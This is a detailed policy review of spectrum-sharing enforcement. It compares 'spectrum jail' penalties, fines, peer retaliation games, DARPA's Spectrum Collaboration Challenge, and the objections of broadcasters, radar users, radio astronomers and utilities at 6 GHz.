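The hardest bands to protect with a spectrum jail are those that incumbents rarely use, even though these look ideal for sharing. An honest entrant has to keep checking for a signal that is almost never there, while a cheat skips the checks and seldom collides with anyone. In the example, protecting an incumbent that is active 2% of the time would require a mean jail sentence of 62.5 steps.

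If that sentence applied everywhere, it would also disrupt sharing with busier incumbents. Near the incumbent that is active half the time, an honest entrant would lose 61% of its time to wrongful punishment. It would do better to stay in its home band, so the gaps it could have used would remain empty.

Woyach suggests a "use it or lose it" rule, under which incumbents must be active for a minimum share of the time to get guaranteed protection. She acknowledges that this wouldn't suit emergency services, which rarely transmit but can't tolerate interference when they do. If they can wait seconds or minutes, entrants might notice that the band has become busy and leave. If they need immediate access, they could broadcast a signal that sends every nearby entrant to its home band. The remaining option is to give them exclusive spectrum and accept that it will usually be idle.

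### Bans or fines

Economists traditionally prefer fines to imprisonment because a fine transfers money, whereas imprisonment wastes what the prisoner could have produced. Woyach replies that banning a radio from transmitting leaves spectrum free for the incumbent and for honest entrants. A ban is also easier to administer because it requires only a temporary link between a radio and an offence, whereas fines require a billing system and a lasting link between each radio and somebody's account.

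Her main objection is that regulators don't know how large a fine should be. A radio can't gain more from cheating than the capacity of the channels it uses, so a regulator can calculate the maximum gain in time or data. But the value of that gain in money depends on customers, prices and competitors. If the regulator sets a very high fine to be safe, innocent users will sometimes have to pay it.

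Woyach compares fines and bans in a simple model where the regulator is uncertain about prices. As the uncertainty grows without limit, so does the fine needed to deter cheating. A ban can take away at most all the extra service that cheating provides. Even this maximum ban raises honest users' cost per unit of service by only 11% if they bear a tenth of the punishment that cheats do.

A rich offender may also treat a fine as a price. Woyach compares this to a parent who collects a child late and treats the penalty as the cost of extra childcare. A company might likewise cheat and pay the fine if its customers valued a service that it couldn't provide honestly. Regulators who want to protect incumbents regardless of what entrants would pay should therefore prefer a ban to a fine.

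These arguments are weaker when cheating can't provide a better maximum service than honesty and the regulator knows the prices. In the model, bans and fines then burden honest users equally. For a small range of other prices, fines burden them less. Woyach also cautions that the model makes bans unusually powerful, because the punishment increases in proportion to the cheating.

Silence is a weak punishment for some users. For a battery-powered device, saving energy may matter more than sending data quickly, so Woyach would make such devices burn energy while in jail. A device that sends urgent messages a few times a day could cheat and then spend its time in jail when it had nothing to send. She leaves that case unsolved, though a fine might work better there.

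### What punishment can guarantee

Muthukumar and Sahai (2017), in *Fundamental Limits on Ex-Post Enforcement and Implications for Spectrum Rights*, examined which rights a spectrum jail can enforce. They modeled sharing between an incumbent and an entrant as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. They showed that an enforcer can assure the incumbent that it will not suffer too much harmful interference, whichever entrant arrives, but not that entrants will always be honest. The enforcer also cannot promise every entrant that the incumbent will never make false accusations, although some entrants can rely on this when sharing is attractive enough to them.

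A refinement of Woyach's model helps to explain why honesty is harder to guarantee than protection. Some cheats do little damage, perhaps because they are far from the incumbent or transmit at low power. Let θ be the probability that a cheating transmission causes harm when the incumbent is active. The enforcer can only act on harm, so the mean sentence now has to exceed

1 / (P_tx × θ × P_catch × β)

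With the earlier figures and θ = 0.05, the minimum sentence is 125 steps. This minimum grows without limit as θ approaches zero. The regulator therefore has to choose a level of harm that incumbents must tolerate and set a sentence long enough to deter anything worse.

Woyach applies the same principle to mistakes. A radio with a faulty sensor might interfere even if its software is designed to obey the rules. This harms the incumbent as much as cheating would, so the sentence should be long enough to make frequent offenders retreat to their home bands. An incumbent would then have a right to protection from excessive harm, whatever the entrant's intentions, but not to a band free of all interference.

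### What the alternatives would cost

*Enforcement and Spectrum Sharing* (Weiss, Altamimi and McHenry, 2013) compares prevention and punishment in an actual band, 1695 to 1710 MHz, where US weather satellites send data to ground stations. The government planned to let mobile phones transmit in the same band while protecting 18 of the stations. Because the stations only receive, only the phones can cause interference.

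| Arrangement | Restriction on phones | Equipment | Main cost or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zones | No transmissions within 72–121 km of a station | A database and, to catch violations, sensors across each zone | About $1.1 billion less revenue from auctioning the band |
| Protection zones | Some transmissions within 14–95 km, if their combined signal at the station stays below a limit | A database and sensors near each station | The cost of settling disputes |
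| Punishment only | No zones, but penalties for exceeding the limit | Sensors near each station | More incidents and disputes |

The equipment is cheap compared with the lost revenue. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a database would initially cost $200,000 and that eight sensors around a station would cost $24,000. Sensors for all 18 stations would cost $432,000, and running them would probably cost at least as much again over their lifetime.

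But the estimates leave out some of the largest potential costs of punishment. Weiss and colleagues could not estimate the cost of adjudication, which might range from binding arbitration to full legal proceedings and would also require staff and reliable records of evidence. They also don't estimate the cost of lost weather data. If an hour of interference ruined an important forecast, the loss would outweigh a small saving on enforcement.

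It was also unclear who would judge a dispute. The FCC had no jurisdiction over federal bands, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which manages them, had no procedure for civil disputes. Automated rulings would be cheaper, but Weiss and colleagues warn that they might not satisfy due process.

If a regulator relied only on penalties, a phone company could decide for itself where transmitting was worth the risk. It would in effect draw its own exclusion zones and adjust them as penalties came in. It would have as much reason to prevent accidental violations as deliberate ones, because it would pay for both. Fines are more practical here than in Woyach's model because a phone company already has an identifiable owner and a bank account. The regulator would still need to revise the penalties regularly to keep interference within the station's limit.

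Prevention could also become less wasteful. The fixed zones are circular because a station's dish turns to follow satellites across the sky, but at any moment the area where a phone could interfere is a smaller oval. The orbits are predictable, so a database could move the restricted area as the dish turns. Weiss and colleagues imagine a satellite pass that closes the band in Baltimore and Wilmington but leaves it open in Washington. Moving the restrictions this way might recover much of the $1.1 billion without relying on punishment, although the paper does not estimate how much.

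### How well the assumptions hold

Woyach's results are mathematical, and their guarantees depend on several assumptions that a working system might not meet. She lists an identification system and secure tokens among the things engineers still have to build.

Woyach assumes that users are rational and selfish, and treats this as a cautious assumption because many designers will build honest radios anyway. The assumption is less cautious for radios that are broken or whose owners don't care about the punishment. A sentence just long enough to deter a rational cheat does little to restrain a radio that keeps offending. With a mean sentence of 6.25 steps, such a radio would still be free half the time near an incumbent that is active 20% of the time. Longer sentences for repeat offenders would help, but the enforcer would have to recognise individual radios and keep a record of each one.

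The regulator needs to know the catch rate, P_catch, to calculate the sentence, but undetected violations don't appear in its records. Suppose it believes the rate is 0.8 when it is 0.4. The 6.25-step sentence would then guarantee protection only to incumbents active at least 40% of the time, instead of 20%.

Some entrants would still behave well near the less active incumbents. At 20% activity, with a wrongful punishment rate of 0.05, an entrant that spent a tenth of each step checking would send 1.62 units per step by sharing honestly and 1.33 by cheating. One that spent half of each step checking would send 1.32 by sharing honestly, so it would do slightly better by cheating. The regulator might not notice its mistake until entrants with worse sensors arrived.

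**A stop order that radios obey.** A jail can't deter anyone who can switch it off. Woyach says the controls must be either tamper-proof or open to verification, which is difficult when software determines how a radio transmits. West, Maas and colleagues note in *SpectraCert* that flexible software-defined radios generally have no technical mechanism for enforcing a licence that changes over time. The protected subsystem in Chapin and Lehr's proposal would help, because a radio that blocked incoming orders would also block its own renewals.

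Radios at 3.5 GHz have cleared a band on command, but this is limited evidence that radios would obey a command to go to jail. A radio that changes channels can keep working, while a jailed radio loses every band, so its owner has more reason to tamper with it.

The enforcer also has to trust radios that report using only their home bands. If it wrongly jailed them in 4% of steps, the mean sentence required in the worked example would double from 6.25 to 12.5 steps. At 8%, no sentence would deter cheating.

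**One entrant at a time.** Woyach offers only a simple model of the combined interference from many radios. It assumes that all the entrants are the same distance from the incumbent and belong to one network, which decides how many may transmit at once. If the network has more data to send than the incumbent's limit allows, its queue grows indefinitely and no jail sentence will deter it from cheating. Even with less data to send, the sentence needed depends on demand, so the regulator might have to adjust it continually.

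Woyach suggests that an early system might respond to interference by jailing every entrant in the area. This would catch cheats reliably, but their honest neighbours would serve the same sentences. With a catch rate of 0.8, a mean sentence of 6.25 steps and an incumbent that is active half the time, one persistent cheat would keep every entrant in the area in jail about 71% of the time. The honest ones would do better to retreat to their home bands, leaving the shared band to the cheat.

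## The case for letting users police one another

A spectrum jail needs an enforcer that can trace interference, sentence offenders and keep their radios silent. Supporters of self-policing would leave much of this work to users, who can punish a neighbour by interfering in return or by refusing to share.

Users often notice interference first because it disrupts their own service, whereas a regulator usually has to wait for a complaint. Users who police one another also don't have to depend on a central operator that may fail, leave the market or favour some users over others. Malki and Weiss (2016), in *Automating Ex-Post Enforcement for Spectrum Sharing*, warn that a closed central database would attract hackers. They add that an outside enforcer would need costly security certification, which might make sharing too expensive to be worthwhile.

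The main argument is that neighbouring users deal with each other repeatedly. Networks in adjoining buildings may share frequencies for years, so a user that gains by interfering today can lose more when the others respond. *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, a 1991 working paper, reports that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised themselves on this basis, watching one another and punishing those who break their agreements.

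### How the threat of retaliation sustains sharing

Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007), in *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, worked out when such threats are enough. They wanted rules that users would follow without an authority checking on them, partly because software-defined radios are hard to certify and easy to alter.

In the model, each user is a transmitter paired with a receiver, and each tries to send data as fast as it can. The users agree on how much power each will transmit on which frequencies. After every step, they can all see what the others did. If anyone has broken the agreement, they all spread their full power across the whole band from then on.

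This threat is credible because flooding the band is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that when all the other users flood the band, each user's best response is to flood it too.

Etkin and colleagues prove that users who are patient enough can sustain any feasible agreement that gives each of them a higher data rate than it would get if everyone flooded the band. They also prove that no agreement can hold a user below that rate, because a user can always get at least that much by flooding the band.

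Suppose two users, A and B, have equal power P, measured relative to background noise. Each receiver picks up the other user's signal at a quarter of the strength of its own. If both flood the band, each sends

log₂(1 + P / (1 + P/4))

bits per second for each hertz of the band. If they divide the band in half, each can concentrate its power in its own half without interference and send

½ log₂(1 + 2P)

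Dividing the band is better only when P is above 4. Below that, background noise limits the users more than interference does. As power increases, the rate from flooding never exceeds 2.32, while the rate from dividing the band keeps rising. With P = 100, A's options are:

| What the users do | A's data rate |
|---|---|
| Both keep to their own half | 3.83 |
| A also uses B's half while B complies | 4.14 |
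| Both flood the band | 2.28 |

Let δ be the value that a user places on the next step relative to the current one. A user with δ = 0.9 values data sent in the next step at 90% of data sent now. If retaliation is permanent, A will comply when

3.83 ≥ (1 − δ) × 4.14 + δ × 2.28

which means that δ must be at least 0.17. Very little patience is necessary, because cheating gains A only about 0.3 in one step and then costs it about 1.55 in every later step. Even one step of retaliation is enough if δ is at least 0.2.

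These figures assume that B notices immediately. If B takes ten steps to respond, A gets the higher rate for all ten, and the minimum δ rises from 0.17 to 0.84. Users must therefore detect breaches quickly as well as expect to meet again.

Users also have to agree on how strongly each receiver picks up each transmitter, because a fair division depends on it. A user might lie about this to get a larger share, so Etkin and colleagues propose several checks. For example, a user that exaggerates how well it receives a neighbour's signal will fail to decode a test message sent at the rate its claimed reception would allow. A failed check triggers the same retaliation as any other breach. Some of the checks work only if many users are close together.

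### Users that cannot retaliate

In this model, a user is protected by the damage it can do to other users. Etkin and colleagues give the example of a strong system with ten times the power of a weak one, such as Wi-Fi beside Bluetooth. When each interferes with the other about as strongly as its power allows, dividing the band equally gives the strong system a rate of 2.20 and the weak one 0.79. If both transmit across the whole band, the strong system gets 2.53 and the weak one 0.12. The strong system therefore has no reason to accept an equal division.

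If the weak transmitter is close to the strong system's receiver, it can reduce the strong system's rate to 0.93 by flooding the band. An equal division then becomes enforceable, although neither system's power has changed. Etkin and colleagues find that in very lopsided cases with fairly strong signals, one user can lose up to half of its fair rate because there is no effective threat.

An incumbent that only receives, such as a weather-satellite station sharing a band with phones, cannot threaten to retaliate. In the two-user example, if B's signal never reached A's receiver, A would get 6.66 by flooding the band and 3.83 by keeping to its half, whatever B did, so A would flood the band however patient it was. *Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games* (2007) similarly cautions that games between users of equal priority are a poor model of sharing between an incumbent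 and an entrant.

Other entrants could punish the offender on the incumbent's behalf. They would need a punishment other than transmitting at full power, because that would add to the interference the incumbent was already suffering.

### The cost of mistaken retaliation

Retaliation also does harm when users misjudge one another. Suppose the two users in the example always comply, but a measurement error makes one of them appear to cheat in 10% of steps. If retaliation lasts ten steps, they spend half their time flooding the band, and their average rate falls from 3.83 to 3.05. If retaliation is permanent, their average rate stays at 2.28 after the first error.

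Etkin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting retaliation to a fixed number of steps, just long enough to deter cheating. With one step of retaliation, the average rate in the example would be 3.68. But the same errors that make honest users look guilty also hide real breaches, and a short punishment does little to deter cheats if they often go undetected.

In *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring*, Xiao and van der Schaar (2012) designed a policy for several entrants that share a band with an incumbent. A monitoring station measures the entrants' combined interference, with some error, and broadcasts a distress signal when its reading exceeds the incumbent's limit. The station cannot identify who is responsible or control anybody's radio.

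The entrants' radios take turns transmitting, one at a time. Each radio keeps the same running account of how much future airtime everyone is due, and the radio with the most urgent claim goes next. After a turn without a distress signal, the radio that has just transmitted usually drops down the queue. After a distress signal, the radios that should have been silent lose some of their claim to future turns, and the radio whose turn it was gains a larger claim.

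Intruding doesn't benefit a user, because it raises the chance of a distress signal, which reduces that user's future airtime. A false alarm takes airtime from silent users too, but they receive a small credit after every quiet turn. Xiao and van der Schaar set the credits and losses so that they cancel out on average for a user that obeys. The airtime one user loses goes to another, whereas retaliating by flooding the band wastes it.

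The policy still requires reasonably good monitoring. Suppose two entrants share a band, false alarms follow 10% of honest turns, and an intruder would gain a fifth of what it could send in a turn of its own. Xiao and van der Schaar's formula gives these minimum values of δ:

| Chance of a distress signal after an intrusion | Minimum δ |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.92 |
| 40% | No value is enough |

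In simulations, the policy outperformed retaliation at every level of measurement error that Xiao and van der Schaar tested, even when they chose the best retaliation length for each case. It also always kept to the incumbent's limit, whereas they had to let the retaliating users exceed it. The policy failed when entrants barely interfered with one another, because an intruder could then send a lot of data during another user's turn. Simultaneous transmission at constant power is more suitable in that case.

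However, the policy brings back some central control. The monitoring station has to be trustworthy, and before sharing begins it collects measurements from the entrants and sets each one's target share. The model also assumes a fixed group of entrants, so it does not cover a device that cheats and then leaves.

### Experiments on people

In laboratory experiments, people often punish one another less carefully than these models assume. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had groups share a simulated common resource. In some groups members could talk, in some they could pay to fine one another, and in some they could do both. Fines without discussion brought little benefit once the cost of imposing and paying them was counted. The most successful groups talked first and agreed on their own system of fines.

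A later experiment casts more doubt on peer punishment. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* tested it on a common resource whose returns were not proportional to people's contributions, which is more realistic than the standard set-up. Punishment did not increase cooperation or yield, whether or not people could also communicate. Communication and informal agreements were significantly more effective, even though the agreements were not binding.

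Mistakes in punishment make matters worse. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) added randomness to punishment in a repeated game where players could contribute to a shared pot. As the randomness increased, players contributed less and punished more. They gained 45% less than in a version without randomness, and they engaged in more antisocial punishment, which harms both sides.

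In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016) compared peer punishment with punishment by a central authority. The two produced similar overall results when players' information about one another was either perfect or extremely poor. With moderately unreliable information, peer punishment escalated and wasted much of the gain from cooperation, although cooperation lasted longer. Unlike central punishment, peer punishment often targeted people who had cooperated.

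Requiring several users to agree before they punish anyone can make their verdicts more accurate, but that is evidently not enough on its own to promote cooperation. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* describes an experiment in which each player had a 20% chance of misperceiving each other player's choice. Since the errors were independent, a majority of the five observers would wrongly see a cooperator as a defector only about 6% of the time, yet consensual punishment did not promote cooperation.

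Field studies suggest that graduated sanctions, which start small and become harsher with repeated or more serious offences, can also limit the harm. Ostrom (2002) associates them with durable self-governed resources and includes them among her design principles. For example, an irrigator who takes water out of turn might pay a token fine the first time and lose access only after persistent offences.

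Graduated sanctions suit unreliable monitoring because honest users rarely reach the severe penalties. If a user that obeys the rules has a 5% chance of being wrongly blamed in each period, its chance of being blamed three times in a row is 1 in 8,000. A persistent cheat whom the others catch 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of being caught three times in a row. This advantage disappears if the errors have a lasting cause, such as a building that distorts every measurement of the same radio. Graduated sanctions also require recognising repeat offenders, which is harder among anonymous devices than in a village. Malki and Weiss's scheme for automated spectrum enforcement includes a graduated response, but it covers only routine interference between users who do not hide their identity.

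### DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

From 2016 to 2019, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a contest for radio networks that could share spectrum without human help. Some teams used machine learning to manage their networks and others used fixed rules. In the final tournament, five networks of ten radios each competed at a time in a test bed that emulated how signals travel. The networks could exchange messages over a separate wired channel, for example to announce which frequencies they planned to use.

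A team earned points for delivering data quickly and reliably, but its score also depended on its rivals. *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), a report by Embedded Intelligence Research, the company behind the team Zylinium, explains that in each second of a match, every team received the worst-performing team's score unless all five had passed a set threshold, in which case each team kept its own.

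Suppose the threshold is 20 and the teams earn 30, 28, 25, 22 and 12 points. They all receive 12. If the leader gives up spectrum worth 4 points and this lifts the weakest team to 21, the leader's score rises from 12 to 26.

Zylinium's network responded to this incentive. It checked the weakest team's score once a second and, if the score fell below 75% of the threshold, gave up spectrum in stages. In one match with 20 MHz available, it used 17 MHz while the weakest team was doing well and 7 MHz while that team was struggling. If Zylinium itself was in last place, its network immediately became as aggressive as possible.

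DARPA protected incumbents with penalties. *Incumbent Radio Systems in the DARPA SC2 Test Bed* (Yim, McKeever and Barcklow, 2019) describes a simulated satellite receiver that measured the combined interference from all the networks. When the interference exceeded a limit, the teams lost points until they had kept it below a stricter limit for a set time, so staying in compliance was easier than returning to it. A simulated radar had a single limit, which applied only while the radar was transmitting.

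Zylinium's radios estimated the radar's timing from its interference reports and transmitted in the gaps. When the satellite receiver reported a violation, all but one of them stopped transmitting. The company describes the results as flawless coexistence with both kinds of incumbent. The penalty depended on combined interference, so DARPA did not need to find out who had caused it, but careful teams could lose points for a rival's transmissions. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Shea, 2020), a presentation on the contest by a co-leader of the winning team, includes a match in which another team's radios left the radar unprotected.

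The clearest comparison with conventional licensing came in December 2018, after about 400 matches among 15 teams. *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) reports that DARPA first measured each network's performance on a fixed 5 MHz, then removed the boundaries. To win a prize, a team had to beat its own baseline while the four other networks in the match also beat theirs. Six teams succeeded, and each received $750,000 (DARPA, 2018). Because each team had five attempts, the result shows that sharing could benefit everyone but is weaker evidence of how reliably it would do so.

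GatorWings, a team from the University of Florida, beat the runner-up by one point in the October 2019 final and won $2 million (DARPA, 2019). Shea says rival teams changed their strategies so quickly in the last weeks that GatorWings' machine-learning system could not keep up, so the team switched to a rule-based expert system.

It is unclear how much the messages between networks contributed. *SC2 CIL* (Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues) notes that nobody could switch them off for comparison during the contest. In the paper's simplified experiment, 8 to 40 pairs of radios chose among 32 channels. Announcing their choices in advance, and sometimes backing off when others had chosen the same channel, increased the total data delivered by 4–12%, with the largest gain when the band was most crowded.

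Shea concludes that the reward structure determined how the networks shared spectrum. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), by a competing team, says the thresholds meant that "no team can win simply by being greedy". In the last round, however, DARPA ranked the five remaining teams within each match and awarded tournament points by rank. Embedded Intelligence Research notes that a team that jammed everyone else would then, at worst, force a draw. It says Zylinium came third mainly because the team realised too late how aggressive the others would be.

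The contest therefore tested shared incentives more than peer punishment. DARPA wrote the scoring rule, measured the interference and deducted the points, and the teams had no formal way to fine or exclude one another. Shea lists incentives and enforcement among the unsolved problems. Outside the contest, the operator of a strong network loses nothing when a weak neighbour's service fails, unless a regulator or a contract ties part of the operator's income to that neighbour's service.

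## The incumbents' case against sharing

Under all these arrangements, entrants get the extra capacity while incumbents bear the risk of interference. Incumbents also object that they can prove harm only after suffering it, and that nobody can recall millions of radios once they are sold.

### Broadcasters and the database operators

The National Association of Broadcasters' *Emergency Motion for Suspension of Operations and Petition for Rulemaking* (2015) asked the FCC to suspend the television-band database until officials could verify its contents. Many device owners had registered false locations and contact details. If a device's registered location is wrong, the database may offer it a channel that a local station is using. If the contact details are also false, the station can't reach the owner about the interference.

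Under the FCC's rules, the party responsible for a device was accountable for its entry in the database. The broadcasters wanted the database operators, which included Google, to be accountable for false entries as well. Operators could confirm an e-mail address and telephone number before accepting a registration, and the FCC could audit operators and penalise those that were slow to correct errors.

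The broadcasters also wanted every device to determine its own position, which would add a few dollars to equipment that cost more than $1,000. The rules let a "professional installer" enter the position instead, but one manufacturer had put its installer's manual online for anyone to use.

Only about 550 devices were in the database at the time. The broadcasters argued that the FCC should therefore act at once, before consumers bought the devices in large numbers. But with so few devices, they could cite little actual interference, and they conceded in their petition that the harms had "yet to materialize on a broad scale". They still asked the FCC to suspend the whole system and to postpone new rules that would have expanded it, some of which they already opposed.

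The FCC eventually adopted their main technical proposal. In 2019 it decided to require fixed devices to determine their own positions and check them at least once a day, and it abolished the installer option, according to its *Second Order on Reconsideration, Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, and Order* (2022).

The broadcasters had less success against Nominet, a British company that the FCC approved as a database operator in September 2018. A month later, they petitioned the FCC to withdraw its approval. They said Nominet had incorrect channel information for hundreds of stations and that, at more than three-quarters of the 26 locations they checked, its database offered at least one channel it should have withheld. Nominet agreed that there were discrepancies, blamed the difficulty of importing data from the FCC's new licensing system, and corrected the procedure within five days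 of the petition.

The FCC rejected the petition in January 2022. It found no "fundamental deficiency" in Nominet and said that errors the company had promptly corrected were not grounds for removing it. The broadcasters had since alleged further errors, but without enough detail for anyone to investigate. The decision had little practical effect, because RED Technologies had taken over the database in 2020. Eggerton points out in *FCC Denies NAB Petition to Revoke White Spaces Certification* that the broadcasters were no longer pressing the matter.

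Removal would have been a severe penalty for a fault that took days to fix, but the broadcasters were right about the fault. The FCC had tested the database and held a 45-day public trial, but Nominet then apparently left some of the corrections out of the version it released, and the broadcasters noticed.

### Radar users at 5 GHz

Federal agencies raised a different problem when Congress asked whether Wi-Fi could use up to 195 MHz more of the 5 GHz range. Users of those frequencies included missile-range radars, Coast Guard ships and military drones. NTIA manages federal spectrum, and its *Evaluation of the 5350-5470 MHz and 5850-5925 MHz Bands* (2013) listed eight risks to radars in the lower band alone.

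The study assumed that the new devices would follow the rules for neighbouring bands, where a Wi-Fi router had to listen for radar for 60 seconds before using a channel and leave within ten seconds of detecting it. Manufacturers designed routers to recognise particular kinds of radar signal, and the certification tests used pulses lasting at least one microsecond. Some radars used shorter pulses, and the military had designed others to avoid detection. Routers that passed the old tests would also remain in use after the military introduced a new radar, even if they could not detect it.

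The rules also required only the router to listen for radar, not the laptops and phones connected to it. A laptop by a window could have a clear path to a radar that the router, behind a wall, could not detect.

The most serious difficulty was that radar operators might not notice the harm. In earlier measurements, NTIA had found that weak interference could make a radar miss targets without warning the operator or the radar's software. It called these losses "insidious" and thought operators were unlikely to report them. An absence of complaints from radar operators is therefore poor evidence that sharing is safe.

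NTIA, however, knew of no documented harm from low-power devices such as laptops, tablets and phones. Most of the documented interference with airport weather radars came from high-power outdoor equipment, usually because someone was operating it without authorisation. The study was also qualitative, so it identified ways harm could occur without estimating how likely they were.

NTIA also assumed that federal agencies would not change their systems or operations to accommodate Wi-Fi, which left all the adjustment to the entrants. Alternatively, incumbents could broadcast a beacon whenever sharing was safe, and entrants would transmit only while they could receive it. If the beacon failed, the entrants would stop transmitting. NTIA described this method but did not include it in its risk evaluation. It noted that beacons could compromise security at sensitive sites and that agencies would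 have to modify every incumbent system. The security problem is hard to avoid, but incumbents and entrants could share the cost of modification.

### Radio astronomers, who only listen

Like the satellite earth stations at 3.5 GHz, a radio telescope only receives, so entrants can't detect it by listening. Astronomers also can't overcome interference by raising the transmit power, because they don't control the signals they study. *Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?* (Hellbourg, 2026) argues that astronomy, weather observation and other sciences that only receive therefore depend almost entirely on others enforcing the rules.

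Even brief interference can ruin an observation. A fast radio burst, a flash of radio waves from space, may last only milliseconds, and astronomers who miss it can't observe it again. A strong signal can also overload a telescope's receiver, corrupting data across a wide range of frequencies for longer than the signal lasts. Exclusion zones help, but some atmospheric conditions carry signals for hundreds of kilometres. Observatories also can't simply install monitors to catch offenders, because the monitors' electronics emit interference too.

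Hellbourg uses a game to show why voluntary restraint is likely to fail. Several operators are asked to stay silent while a telescope makes an observation. For each operator, let G be the gain from transmitting anyway, C the cost of complying, F the penalty for a violation and p the catch rate. Complying yields −C and violating yields G − pF, so an operator will violate if

G + C > pF

If the gain is 4, the cost of complying is 2 and the penalty is 20, the enforcer must trace at least 30% of violations. That threshold may be too high, because Hellbourg's examples of the gain and the cost of complying overlap. If the cost of complying is just revenue that the gain already includes, the formula counts it twice, and tracing 20% would be enough. Any loss of future access adds to the penalty, but only when the enforcer catches the operator.

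Even a good compliance rate may not protect the telescope, because one violator can ruin an observation. If there are N operators, each with an independent probability q of violating, the chance of a quiet interval is

(1 − q)ᴺ

If 100 operators each comply 99% of the time, only 37% of intervals are quiet for the telescope. Raising that to 99% would require each operator to break the rules no more than about once in 10,000 intervals.

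The assumption that operators fail independently matters. If one database controlled all 100 operators and failed in 1% of intervals, the operators would all transmit in those intervals and the other 99% of intervals would be quiet. For a telescope, those quiet intervals are a strong argument for central permission over spectrum jail, which can begin only after the observation is lost.

Hellbourg would keep permanent protection for irreplaceable frequencies, such as those around the 21-centimetre signal from hydrogen, but allow some sharing in nearby bands. In those bands, "just-in-time quiet zones" would silence transmitters in a given area during important observations. If the database or its connections failed, entrants would have to stop transmitting. He also wants transmissions to carry identifying marks so that violations are easier to trace.

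### The dispute at 6 GHz

In April 2020 the FCC opened the band from 5.925 to 7.125 GHz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices. Power companies use microwave links in this band to monitor and control the grid. Emergency services, telephone companies and broadcasters use it too. Low-power indoor devices don't have to consult a database, so no operator can withdraw their permission if they cause interference.

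Utilities had made way for newer services before. Many had moved to 6 GHz in the 1990s because the FCC required them to leave the 2 GHz band, according to the American Public Power Association (2022). Before the FCC's decision, groups including NRECA, which represents rural electric cooperatives, commissioned a study of the Houston area. It predicted that the FCC's plan would cause unacceptable interference to every existing point-to-point link there.

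Utilities, AT&T and other licence holders took the FCC to court. According to Justia's *AT&T Services, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), they argued that harmful interference could still occur despite the FCC's safeguards, and that the band carried services vital to public safety. In December 2021 a federal appeals court upheld nearly all of the FCC's decision. Next TV's *Federal Court Upholds Unlicensed WiFi in 6-GHz Band* reports that the judges considered the risk of interference a technical question on which they owed the FCC "significant deference".

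The broadcasters, who use portable links for work such as news reporting, won a partial victory in court. They said that similar links at 2.4 GHz already suffered interference even though Wi-Fi devices there listen and take turns. The court told the FCC to consider whether the same would happen at 6 GHz, according to the law firm Mintz (2022).

A court that defers to a regulator can uphold its judgement as reasonable without deciding whether it was correct. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2024) knew of only limited field testing done before the rules took effect. Most measurements since then have come from the utilities and their partners.

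In 2021 the utility Southern Company tested certified indoor routers on a working link between Columbus and Fortson, Georgia. Daily Energy Insider's *Utilities ask FCC to delay opening of 6 GHz* describes tests at sites along a 9.5-mile corridor, including a tyre shop and a hotel. The testers concluded that the routers would cause harmful interference, but consumer electronics companies had reported different results from their own tests.

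Kilbourne (2025), in a presentation for the power industry, reports that interference from ordinary data transmissions reached 25.7 dB. Beacon signals, which a router sends even when nobody is using it, produced up to 10 dB of interference 285 metres away. Kilbourne also reports that a Wi-Fi signal can disable a microwave link even when it reaches the receiver at a hundredth of the strength of the link's own signal. FirstEnergy, another utility, found in tests that interference from several devices adds up, according to the Utilities Technology Council (2023).

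These results are strong evidence that indoor routers can disturb a microwave link. They are much weaker evidence of how often routers in ordinary homes do so, which depends on where people put them and how much of the signal the walls block. The utilities reply that a lack of reported failures proves little. Kilbourne warns that current equipment doesn't show clearly when interference is affecting a link, so relying on reports from the field creates a "false sense of success".

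### Fragile receivers and idle bands

Entrants often reply that the incumbent's receiver is at fault. A receiver with a poor filter may pick up a legal transmission on a neighbouring frequency, which its owner will experience as interference. Regulators have few ways to discourage poor receivers because, as Hellbourg notes, they license transmitters and generally keep no record of receivers.

One remedy is a receiver standard, which sets how much interference a receiver must tolerate. Suppose the standard is 10 units and an entrant produces 6. An incumbent whose receiver fails at 4 would have to replace it or accept the disruption. If the entrant produced 12, the entrant would be at fault. A presidential advisory council suggested receiver standards in 2012, and Woyach credits it with starting a debate about how to stop incumbents from hoarding their bands.

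Receiver standards can't prevent every case of interference. A better filter blocks signals on neighbouring frequencies, but it can't remove energy that a badly designed transmitter spills into the receiver's own channel. NTIA found that some Wi-Fi equipment had interfered with airport weather radars in this way. Some receivers, such as radio telescopes, also have to be highly sensitive to do their job.

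Entrants also argue that incumbents leave much of their spectrum idle. This is a reasonable complaint against a licence holder that seldom transmits, but measurements of transmissions can't show whether a telescope is observing. Hellbourg adds that there may be little demand for sharing in remote areas, where many observatories are.

His argument also has a weakness. Astronomers observe outside their protected bands too, because the expansion of the universe shifts signals from distant objects to other frequencies. For many observations, doubling the bandwidth improves sensitivity by about 40%. Astronomers could therefore use almost any quiet spectrum, so showing that they would benefit from a band is not enough to justify giving it to them.

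### What a complaint should cost

An incumbent is usually the first to know that its messages aren't getting through, so a spectrum jail might rely on its reports. But an incumbent could use false reports to get an entrant jailed so often that the entrant retreats to its home band.

Woyach proposes charging the incumbent for each report, perhaps with a short ban on its own transmissions. If the price is too low, the incumbent will report harm that did not occur. If it is too high, the incumbent will put up with real harm. In her model, the incumbent minimises its cost per delivered message:

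(1 + price × reports per message) / share of messages delivered

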